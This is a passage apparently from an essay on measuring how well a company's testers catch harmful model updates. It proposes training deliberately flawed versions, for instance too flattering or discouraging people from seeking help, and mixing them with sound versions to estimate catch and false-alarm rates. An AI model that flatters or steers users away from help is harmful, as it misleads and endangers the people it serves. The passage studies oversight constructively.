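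Such a record would grow slowly. A company that makes five major updates a year, 10% of them harmful, would see one harmful update every two years. It could learn faster by deliberately making flawed models. Engineers could train 30 versions with subtle faults, such as a little too much flattery or a tendency to discourage people from seeking help, and mix them with 30 sound ones. If testers objected to 24 of the flawed versions and 6 of the sound ones, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 63 to 90% for the share of flawed versions they catch and 10 to 37% for the false alarm rate. That would be enough to tell a team like A from a team like B within weeks. But engineers can plant only faults they have thought of, so the company would still need the record from real launches to learn how well its testers notice other faults.
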